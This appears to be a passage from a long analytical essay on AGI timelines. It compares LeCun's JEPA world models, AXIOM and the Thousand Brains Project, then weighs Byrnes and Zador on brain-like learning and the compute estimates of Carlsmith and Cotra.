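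LeCun's 2022 position paper described a much larger system around this planner. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a cost module scores predicted futures, an actor searches for actions, and a short-term memory stores what has happened. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which the system carries out only the first step of its best-scoring plan, then plans again.

The position paper left two large parts of the design unspecified. One was hierarchical planning, which settles the large steps of a task before the small ones, as OaK's options are meant to do. LeCun sketched a stack of JEPAs for this, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail, but had no working method for training and using one. The other was the configurator, a module that configures the other modules for the task (LeCun, 2023). When a kitchen robot stops chopping onions to answer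 the door, the configurator would have to change what the robot looks for and which outcomes it tries to avoid. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to do this, and how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

These gaps resemble those in OaK, which also lacks a way to invent useful units of action and to decide what to think about. LeCun and Sutton start from different learning signals but leave similar gaps, which is some evidence that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from either approach.

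### V-JEPA 2 on a real robot

The largest published test of the idea comes from LeCun's old group at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid patches of each clip, and the model had to predict the encodings of the hidden patches from the rest. In symbols, it minimised

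‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁,

where *x* is the clip with patches missing, *y* is the complete clip and Δ marks which patches are missing. The error is the sum of the absolute differences, over the hidden patches only. *Ē* is a copy of the encoder that follows the original slowly, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training can't adjust the target directly. In practice this prevents collapse, though theorists only partly understand why.

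The second stage used less than 62 hours of video from the Droid data set, in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, which also received the arm's position and movements. The clips had no task or reward labels and included failed attempts. The researchers then ran the finished model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two labs that had contributed no data.

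They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements and had trained on more than a million recordings before the group adapted it to Droid. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each lab:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
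| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's claim that watching can replace much of the practice. Each figure comes from only twenty trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap in grasping cups is too large to be luck.

In the pick-and-place tasks, however, the researchers did the hierarchical planning themselves. They supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner looked only one step ahead and switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of the arm's movements from the picture. Each action took 16 seconds to plan,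 so planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task took nearly five minutes.

The model doesn't improve with practice either. Its weights, like an LLM's, stay fixed while it plans, so it would grasp the hundredth box no better than the first. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should estimate how reliable their predictions are, try actions whose results they can't predict, and correct their models afterwards, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel do none of this, since both learn from recordings made by people or other programs. By the definition used here, they are components of a self-learning architecture.

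Scaling up raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. To get this gain, Assran and colleagues used eleven times as many videos, a model more than three times as large, longer training and higher-resolution clips. Forecasters can't extend this trend the way they extend LLM trends, partly because accuracy can rise by at most another 11.8 points. They can't rely on the training loss instead. *OmniRAS* (2026), which trained the later V-JEPA 2.1 further on videos of surgery, points out that JEPA's loss can fall without the encodings becoming more useful. The encoder changes the target as well as the prediction, whereas an LLM's target, the next word, is fixed. A trend line for JEPA therefore has to be based on separate tests of ability, and so far there are few of these.

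### What AMI Labs has produced

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. It was Europe's largest seed round until Silver's company raised more a month later. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Toyota's venture fund. Alexandre LeBrun runs the company, and LeCun is executive chairman. In early June, the company had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

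The company hopes to sell systems for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, Observer reports. Its longer-term aim is a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system, and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* found no timeline for releasing even the first model. LeBrun says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project "starts with fundamental research", and contrasts it with start-ups that release a product within three months.

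Its most informative result so far appeared in October in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the hierarchical planning that the 2022 paper left open. The system is a stack of up to four JEPAs. Each level receives the encodings of the level below and predicts in steps twice as long. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. This repeats down to the level that controls the motors.

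In AntMaze, one of the tests, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The bottom level's encoding includes the position of the legs. The legs swing too quickly for a higher level to predict, so training removes them from that level's encoding and keeps the robot's place in the maze. Nobody had to specify that legs don't matter for finding a route. The robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels used less compute. A fourth level brought no further gain.

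Most of the improvement depended on combining subgoals with more abstract descriptions of them. When the researchers measured distance to the goal in the third level's encoding but still planned the whole route at once, the success rate was only 22%. When they planned in stages but gave every level the same encoding, it was a little over half of H-JEPA's.

H-JEPA is an advance on the 2022 sketch, but how well it works depends on the data. Training removed fast-changing details only where some things changed much faster than others, which was the case in walking and navigation but hardly at all in handling objects. On the block-pushing task, a three-level system performed badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. With real robot video, where the room and lighting changed from clip to clip, the basic method encoded the background instead of the robot, and the planner's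 score fell to zero. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to work out which action connected two frames. They scored the resulting plans by how closely these matched a human operator's path, without running them on a robot.

People also choose a fixed step length for each level. An H-JEPA step ends when its time is up, while an OaK option ends when the agent reaches the door, however long that takes. Zhang and colleagues list variable-length steps and goals stated in words as future work, but they don't address the configurator.

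Other groups have found problems with the planner's assumption that a smaller distance between encodings means progress towards the goal. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) shows that preventing collapse doesn't make these distances meaningful. In one task, the models encoded upright and tipped cups similarly, so a plan that knocked the cup over could still look close to success. With goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38–52% of trials with the cup and 41–76% of trials in a task with a cliff, depending on how the model prevented collapse. Replanning couldn't fix most of these failures because they were irreversible.

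*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which the encodings stay varied but omit physical facts that the planner needs. Training the encoder to output those facts improved planning, especially when data were scarce, but someone has to supply the facts, so the system learns less on its own. *FF-JEPA* (2026), from a group at KU Leuven, addresses the need for goal pictures by adding a second model that proposes the next subgoal. In preliminary results on block-pushing, it succeeded over distances at which a single-level planner failed.

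Progress may be further along than these papers show. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy. The company had promised in March to favour open-source releases, and it did publish H-JEPA with its code.

### Do LLMs and video generators have world models too?

LeCun's forecast depends on his view that other kinds of AI can't learn what JEPA is meant to learn. But Patel, among others, thinks that LLMs already have world models. Video generators challenge LeCun's view more directly because, like JEPA, they learn from video. Maes and colleagues list several that simulate games such as Minecraft well enough for an agent to practise inside the simulation, which suggests that predicting pixels isn't hopeless.

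LeCun replies that a generator wastes capacity on details it can't know, and Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports a similar argument for JEPA from his colleague Pascale Fung. The best evidence is an experiment by Assran and colleagues, who adapted Nvidia's video generator Cosmos to the same robot data and used it to plan. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing a cup or a box. In the same lab, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box.

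The comparison shows that planning with pictures was slow in 2025, but it isn't a fair test of what video generators can learn. JEPA's own developers adapted Cosmos, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with it, and it ran so slowly that they searched only a tenth as many candidate plans as with JEPA. Faster chips would narrow that gap. A generator can also help an agent that doesn't plan, if the agent practises inside it beforehand and then acts on what it learned.

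LeCun argues that LLMs produce an answer one word at a time without searching for the best answer. He acknowledges that newer systems generate many candidates and select among them, but he calls this a primitive form of search. He thinks an AI should search among abstract states of the world instead of strings of words. He also expects LLMs to fail on the endless unusual questions that their training didn't cover.

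Some of LeCun's claims look weaker now than when he made them. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs can't truly reason or plan, according to Tech Times, and by November an LLM had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His argument is stronger for the physical world, where nobody can check a million attempts by computer. He has also been inconsistent about how limited LLMs are. In June he told an audience in Paris that better language models could be one path forward but "kind of a slow way". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called them a dead end at another conference three weeks later. The difference matters for a timeline because a slow approach that is already making progress could still reach human-level ability before a faster one that needs several inventions.

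LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in an October study that a small model trained on the right data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). This supports the view that size can't make up for the wrong data. But a good picture is only useful if the system can do something with it, and LLMs currently do far more with theirs.

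The two approaches may also merge. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to an LLM, and the combined model set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. If JEPA proves valuable, LLM developers could use it to help their models see and predict movement, much as they could adopt Sutton's continual learning.

### LeCun's dates

LeCun has predicted dates for several different events. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new kind of architecture to replace LLMs as the central component of AI systems in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. This forecast is about which method developers will use, so it could come true while AI remained well below human level. It could also be hard to judge if the leading systems of 2030 are LLMs that contain a JEPA.

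Two months later, at Nvidia's GTC conference, he predicted that systems that plan with world models would work on a small scale within the same three to five years. They would then have to be scaled up to reach human level, and he gave no firm date for that. H-JEPA's results in simulated mazes are roughly the kind of progress to expect by now if this forecast is right, though a small working system would also have to act in the real world.

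In a December 2025 podcast interview, LeCun gave an optimistic estimate of five to ten years for AI to come close to human intelligence, or at least to a dog's, which would be about 2030 to 2035. He added that AI researchers have repeatedly run into obstacles they hadn't foreseen, and that another one could make it twenty years or more. He considers reaching a dog's level the hard part, because a dog already understands the physical world and can plan. He thinks an AI that matched a dog would have most of the ingredients of human intelligence.

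That last step is the most doubtful part of his timeline, because he assumes that language and abstract thought are fairly easy to add. The success of LLMs gives him some support, since machines learned to handle language long before they could clear a table. But nobody has yet combined such skills with a dog-like understanding of the world, so any estimate of how long that will take is a guess.

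LeCun's statements in 2026 have been less precise. He told Manyika that machines will match people in every domain "at some point in the future", and that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. In June, he said only that an AI as capable as a country of geniuses wouldn't arrive next year. He didn't withdraw his earlier range in either statement. He was scornful of small, secretive teams that claim they will reach AGI within a few years. His own company was also small then, but it was publishing research and promising much less.

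### Two smaller programmes: AXIOM and the Thousand Brains Project

Some researchers think JEPA still relies too heavily on conventional deep learning, which needs a lot of data and tends to overwrite old knowledge. AXIOM, from the company Verses, replaces deep learning with active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent models what causes its observations and chooses actions that should both bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. AXIOM scores each plan by adding its expected reward to its expected information gain.

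AXIOM's world model divides each frame of a video game into objects and describes their movement with a small set of simple rules, such as falling at a steady speed or bouncing off a wall. When an object does something that no existing rule explains, AXIOM immediately adds a new one, and from time to time it merges rules that turn out to be the same. It can therefore learn from a single event, without the millions of small weight adjustments that a neural network needs.

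Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues tested AXIOM in 2025 on ten simple games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. It matched or beat two strong deep-learning agents, including DreamerV3, which had hundreds of times as many parameters. But the team had designed the games itself, using a few plainly coloured shapes that move in regular ways, and had built into AXIOM the assumption that the world consists of such objects. The researchers name this as the main limitation, and they leave tests on Atari and Minecraft for later. AXIOM shows that the right assumptions can save a lot of data, but a general learner would have to find them for itself, including in places like an office, where the important objects are not simple coloured shapes.

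Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot who later turned to neuroscience, bases his assumptions on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He argues that it consists of many thousands of nearly identical columns, and that each column learns whole models of objects by combining what it senses with where it senses it. The Thousand Brains Project has built a first version of such a system, called Monty. As a sensor moves across a mug, a learning module stores each feature and its location on the mug, such as a handle halfway down one side. To recognise an object later, the module keeps a list of possible objects and orientations, then moves the sensor to a spot that would tell them apart. Several modules with different sensors can reach an answer in fewer movements by voting.

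In 2025 Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects, and it recognised roughly nine in ten, including from unfamiliar angles. Monty stores a separate model of each object, so learning a new object left the other models almost intact. A standard vision network that learned the objects in sequence forgot the early ones. Monty has a basic form of the continual learning that Oak Lab is still trying to build into neural networks.

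However, it has this only for a very narrow skill. Monty had to name rigid, stationary objects and work out which way they faced. Hawkins believes that columns handle abstract ideas the same way, placing concepts in a kind of space and moving between them as a finger moves over a mug. If he is right, much of the remaining work would be connecting more copies of a module that already exists. No experiment with Monty has tested that yet, so the case for it rests on the anatomy of the brain.

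## Arguments from the brain: a working example and estimates of compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, shares Hawkins's view that the cortex repeats one learning algorithm many times. He uses this view to argue that a kind of AI far more capable than LLMs must be possible, and to estimate how little compute it would need. He hopes nobody builds such an AI soon, because he thinks nobody would know how to control it. He deliberately says little about how the algorithm might work.

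Critics therefore have an argument to test, but no design. In *Foom & Doom 1* it has roughly four steps:

1. The cortex, which handles language, planning and most other complex thought, is a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing useful.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte.
3. People with this one design learned to farm, do physics and build rockets, none of which much resembles life on the African savannah.
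4. A compact, general and efficient learning algorithm therefore exists, and people can in principle find it and run it on chips.

Neuroscientists disagree about the first of these and about what follows from the second. Someone could also accept all four and still doubt that anyone will find the algorithm soon.

### How much of the cortex is ready-made?

Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of characteristic neurons. Similar tissue handles sight, hearing, movement and language. One algorithm given different inputs would explain this, just as the transformer, a single network design, can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter he revised in January 2026, he adds that six-layer cortex shades gradually into an older kind with three layers. He would expect this from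 one algorithm with different settings, but not from two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, because there is no series of useful programs between them.

Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to describe a part of the brain that is useless to the animal until it has learned something. He thinks this is true of more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex. The genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he doesn't mean that the cortex is a blank slate. The remaining parts of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, come ready-made and provide reflexes and drives such as hunger and curiosity.

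In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Zador also gives examples from the parts of the brain that Byrnes thinks start out useless. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and adults have a particular area of cortex for the task. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, which Byrnes counts as cortex, immediately form a map of the space. Zador concludes that animals learn quickly because they inherit a scaffold and only have to fill it in.

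Byrnes replies that innate behaviour reveals little about the cortex unless someone shows that the cortex produces it. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. He also distrusts much of the evidence from babies. Two respected books reported that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. In the next chapter, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that the brainstem directs a baby's attention to faces and speech, which would give the cortex plenty of practice with both.

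Another of his arguments concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum alone has about 50 billion. Each seems to connect at random to a few of the inputs near it, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring. Random connections can't encode an inherited skill, so whatever receives their output has to learn to interpret it.

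These replies work well for colts and burrows but less well for the rat's map of space. Byrnes could answer that the hippocampus learns the map very fast, but then its learning algorithm must have strong expectations about space built in, which is close to what Zador means by a scaffold. The disagreement is about how much structure has to come with the learning rule, which a designer would need to know.

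Byrnes admits that the structure could be complicated. One study he cites divides the cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. He thinks engineers could copy much of this structure from published neuroscience, and that some of it isn't necessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and people can hold down a job without a cerebellum. He says his view is not the consensus. He expects Hawkins and many computational neuroscientists to agree with most of it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to reject it.

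Language shows how hard the dispute is to settle. Zador told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, that children learn language easily because they have circuits "primed and ready" for it. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them and created a new sign language. He argues from this that the brain does more than imitate, since an LLM trained on text without grammar wouldn't invent a grammar. But the example fits Zador's view at least as well, since children with circuits primed for grammar might be expected to produce one unprompted.

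### What fits in a genome

Both men rely on the small size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, and since there are four possible letters, each carries two bits. The total is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. To record which neuron a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

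10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to store a trained brain, even if it held nothing else, so evolution can't pass one on the way a developer can copy a trained LLM. The weights of GPT-3, the 2020 model that the first ChatGPT was developed from, take up 700 gigabytes uncompressed.

Byrnes infers that the genome must mostly specify how to learn. Zador infers that it holds compact wiring rules that can still produce specific skills. He and his colleagues tested this with artificial networks.

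Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network took labels for any two neurons in the large one and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then used it to build a new copy of the large network, which they tested before any further training. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network it described, the copy recognised 94% of digits, against about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it still recognised 79%. In a test on colour photographs of animals and vehicles, a copy built with 92-fold compression classified 76% correctly, against 89% after full training.

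So a small genome can pass on a real skill, and its size doesn't prove that the cortex starts out useless. But although the copies began at a higher score, they didn't learn any faster afterwards. When the researchers taught the digit network to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. They found some benefit when they transferred only the early layers of the photograph network to a task with house numbers. The experiment is good evidence for innate behaviour and much weaker evidence for Zador's larger claim that inherited structure is why animals learn so quickly. It also compressed the networks hundreds of times less than the genome compresses the brain's wiring.

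A short description can also be hard to discover. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observed that someone could explain most of how a modern LLM works in about 30 pages, yet researchers needed many years to work out what belongs in those pages. The same commenter thinks the brain looks far more complicated than an LLM. Three-quarters of a gigabyte is tiny next to a list of synapses, but it is still hundreds of thousands of pages of text.

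### Did evolution do the pre-training?

Zador describes learning within one life as an inner loop inside the outer loop of evolution, which has tested quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. An artificial network starts with random weights, so its training has to do what both loops do for an animal. If he is right, it's misleading to say that a child learns from much less data than an LLM, because the child inherits the results of evolution's search. A self-learning system that starts from scratch might then need far more than one lifetime of experience.

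Byrnes accepts that evolution produced the learning algorithm but denies that it built much knowledge of the world into the cortex. The genome has little room for such knowledge, and evolution could not have prepared anyone for quantum mechanics. He can see how an algorithm based on very general regularities, such as "things are often composed of other things", might eventually arrive at quantum mechanics, but not how a huge collection of tricks for surviving on the savannah would. On this account, engineers have to find the algorithm, but they can study the brain instead of repeating evolution's search.

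Zador concedes much of this. He notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and that the human brain seems to use no basic principle that a mouse's lacks. The mammalian cortex evolved about 100 million years ago and modern humans only a few hundred thousand years ago, so he thinks the step from mouse to human might be small. LeCun makes a similar argument about dogs. But Zador says that what people call general intelligence "is not general at all". He compares a brain with a bird and a computer with an aeroplane, which flies faster than any bird but can't dive into water and catch a fish. He argues that a machine that does what people do will have to follow the brain's design principles.

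Physics is the best evidence against Zador here, since human brains mastered it without having evolved for it, though it took billions of people building on what earlier generations had written down. Byrnes replies, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, that billions of rocks couldn't have done it in any length of time, and nor could billions of today's LLMs, so the ability must come from the individual brain. That seems right, but the dependence on earlier work still limits what one lifetime of learning can be expected to produce. A person who grows up today can learn physics because others have already worked it out. A machine with a human's learning ability and 30 years of experience would need that knowledge too, and Byrnes does expect its makers to supply books and videos. A system like Silver's superlearner, which starts without any of them, might need many lifetimes.

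### The lifetime anchor

How much calculation does a brain do? Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four ways of answering. The one that Byrnes uses counts signals. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and Carlsmith estimates how many spikes pass through synapses each second and how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each:

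| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes through each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the report, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In early 2023, 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a higher median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a human-level AI five years after the first one appears.

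Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned Carlsmith's figure into an estimate of training compute in a 2020 draft report. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that grows to adulthood at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is the lifetime anchor. Cotra estimated that this much compute would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied the amount of compute by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected the first human-made learning algorithms to be much less efficient than the brain's. The result is about 10²⁷ FLOP.

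One of her reasons was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Another came from comparing human technology with nature. Making an artificial device typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart, and running one takes 10 to 1,000 times as much.

Byrnes rejects the factor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He argues that Carlsmith has already converted neurons into computer arithmetic, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He also expects direct software to need much less arithmetic than a simulation of neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He later found a similar case in the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games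 console that ran at about 3 MHz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3 GHz computer, a thousand times faster, though rougher imitations had worked on 25 MHz machines.

The double-counting objection is valid against the comparison with natural energy use, but not against the point about data. An algorithm that needs a thousand lifetimes of experience will need roughly a thousand lifetimes of compute, however efficiently it runs. Byrnes responds by assuming that the new algorithm will be the brain's and so will learn from as little data as the brain does. The right factor, 1 or 1,000, therefore depends on how closely the first human-level learner resembles a brain.

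LLMs provide a rough check. A commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimated that the language areas of the cortex perform 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP during childhood and youth. GPT-3's training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 to 300 times as much, yet GPT-3 used language less capably than an adult. So a penalty of hundreds of times or more looks realistic for LLMs. This comparison doesn't show what the penalty would be for a different algorithm.

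Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast, mainly because, if it were right, a company could probably already have trained a transformative AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game *StarCraft II*, had used 10²³ FLOP by 2019, and several companies could have paid for ten or a thousand times more. Byrnes replies that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has invented. He concludes that large training runs hadn't produced human-level AI because an idea was missing, whereas Cotra concluded from the same fact that more compute was probably necessary.

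At the other extreme, her evolution anchor assumes that developers have to repeat evolution's search. It adds up the computation of animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is 100 trillion times the lifetime anchor with its penalty, so the compute required depends heavily on whether developers have to rerun Zador's outer loop.

The largest training runs of 2026 are probably close to the lower of these figures. Developers no longer publish how much compute they use, but GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly in 2022. If the largest runs have since grown three- or fourfold each year, they have reached 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the lifetime anchor even with Cotra's factor of 1,000. LLMs trained with that much compute can prove famous conjectures but still don't learn a new job as a person does. So either the anchor is too low, or this much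 compute isn't enough without a better algorithm. To reach the evolution anchor, runs would have to keep growing fourfold every year for about 23 more years, which is hard to imagine.

### A thousand times less than GPT-4

Byrnes's own estimate is far below 10²⁷. He expects a brain-like AI to go from random weights to human level with a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP.

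A processor that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or 231 days, at full use. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten such chips, which would finish in just over three weeks.

The claim is bolder than it looks, because 2 × 10²² FLOP is a fiftieth of the basic lifetime anchor. Byrnes reaches this figure by choosing low values within Carlsmith's range and then going further. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is much more likely than 10¹⁵, since many neurons have far fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and 1 FLOP per spike to 100. To be cautious, he puts the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which gives 10²³ FLOP over 30 years. Training with 2 × 10²² FLOP would therefore use a fifth of his cautious estimate for the brain over that period.

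The rest of the reduction comes from running the algorithm directly in software instead of simulating neurons. Byrnes suggests that this could cut the total by a factor of perhaps 100, but acknowledges that he gives no justification for the number. Someone who accepts the pocket-calculator analogy might still choose a factor of 10, or might think that the brain's hardware suits its algorithm so well that chips gain nothing.

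The table shows how the estimates compare, again with processors of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full use:

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | One processor | 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's claim | 2 × 10²² | 8 months | 3 minutes |
| Ten times higher | 2 × 10²³ | 6 years | 33 minutes |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 32 years | 3 hours |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 2 × 10²⁵ | 630 years | 2 days |
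| Lifetime anchor × 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 32,000 years | 4 months |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁸ years | 32 trillion years |

Real runs take longer, because processors rarely work at full speed and some steps have to wait for others, so nobody could train an artificial mind in three minutes. But if the brain does ten times as much calculation as Byrnes assumes, a researcher needs ten processors instead of one for eight months, which a university could easily afford.

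Memory could matter more than arithmetic, because a processor has to fetch each number from memory before using it, and fetching is often the slower step. Byrnes's standard example, the RTX 4090 gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second but fetches only 10¹² bytes per second. A commenter argued that a brain-sized network would need to fetch about one byte for every synaptic operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. At that rate, running the network in real time would take about a hundred of these cards.

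Byrnes answers that the brain stores much less than its synapse count suggests. He first guessed, from a comparison with LLMs, that it holds at most 10 gigabytes of knowledge, which one card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes would have to rely on his further point that most memories are dormant at any given moment.

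The commenter's deeper objection is that stored knowledge is the wrong thing to count. Many patches of visual cortex detect the same kinds of edges in different parts of the scene, so their knowledge is repetitive and easy to compress, but each patch still has to do its own work at the same time as the others. Compressing a network saves memory but usually increases the calculation needed for each answer. If every connection needs its own byte, a network with 68 trillion connections, another reader's count, would take up 68 terabytes and need about 850 H100s just to hold it.

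Limited bandwidth would affect a self-learning system more than an LLM. LLM developers train on many texts at once, so each weight a chip fetches is used in thousands of calculations. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience, as Sutton proposes, processes only one moment at a time. Byrnes suggests that many copies could learn in parallel and merge what they learn, though nobody has shown this with an algorithm like the brain's. If bandwidth held each processor to a hundredth of its full speed, his eight months on one processor would become 63 years, or eight months on a hundred processors. If the estimate of the brain's compute were also ten times higher, finishing in eight months would take a thousand processors. A hobbyist couldn't afford that many, but the largest AI companies have hundreds of times more.

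Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed once researchers had spent about three years improving the algorithm. Asked how he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thought the most likely reason was that researchers would miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. Cotra's factor is meant to cover much the same possibility.

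### Why enough compute doesn't give a date

A compute estimate can show when hardware will stop being the obstacle. If the basic lifetime anchor is right, that happened by about 2019, when 10²⁴ FLOP cost $10 million. If Byrnes is right, it happened earlier. Nobody trained a human-level AI at either point because nobody had the algorithm, and the estimate does not indicate how long finding it will take. A compute estimate rules out early dates only if the required compute is still out of reach, as it is under the evolution anchor.

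Extra compute may still bring the date forward. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than Byrnes thinks necessary, so a company could succeed with an algorithm 100,000 times less efficient than the one he has in mind. The commenter who mentioned the 30-page guide argues that someone will train a cruder version on a large cluster before anyone can train a brain-like AI on one chip. As compute grows, more kinds of algorithm become good enough, so researchers are more likely to find one. But nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, so this effect can't be converted into years either.

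The brain at least gives researchers something to search for and a place to look. Zador hoped in 2019 that a project to trace every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would soon help AI designers. Researchers published that map in 2025. It shows how the neurons connect, but not the rules by which the connections change with experience, which a designer would most want to know. Byrnes says that researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. He points out that if one of the theories were correct and complete, a computer running it could do what a cortex does.

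### Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years

Byrnes made this guess in June 2025, so it runs from 2030 to 2050. He gave the same range in the January 2026 revision of his series. He attaches no probabilities to it and acknowledges that the true figure could be lower or higher.

For the early end, he points out that people went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. That required building huge data centres and training a large workforce, and a method that needs little compute could skip most of that work. Deep learning was still a minor research area in 2012. But given the current state of the research, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years.

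For the late end, Byrnes argues that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework. His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, 17 months after Byrnes gave the example. The hypothesis still shows that a problem can stay open for a very long time, but also that a solution can then come abruptly.

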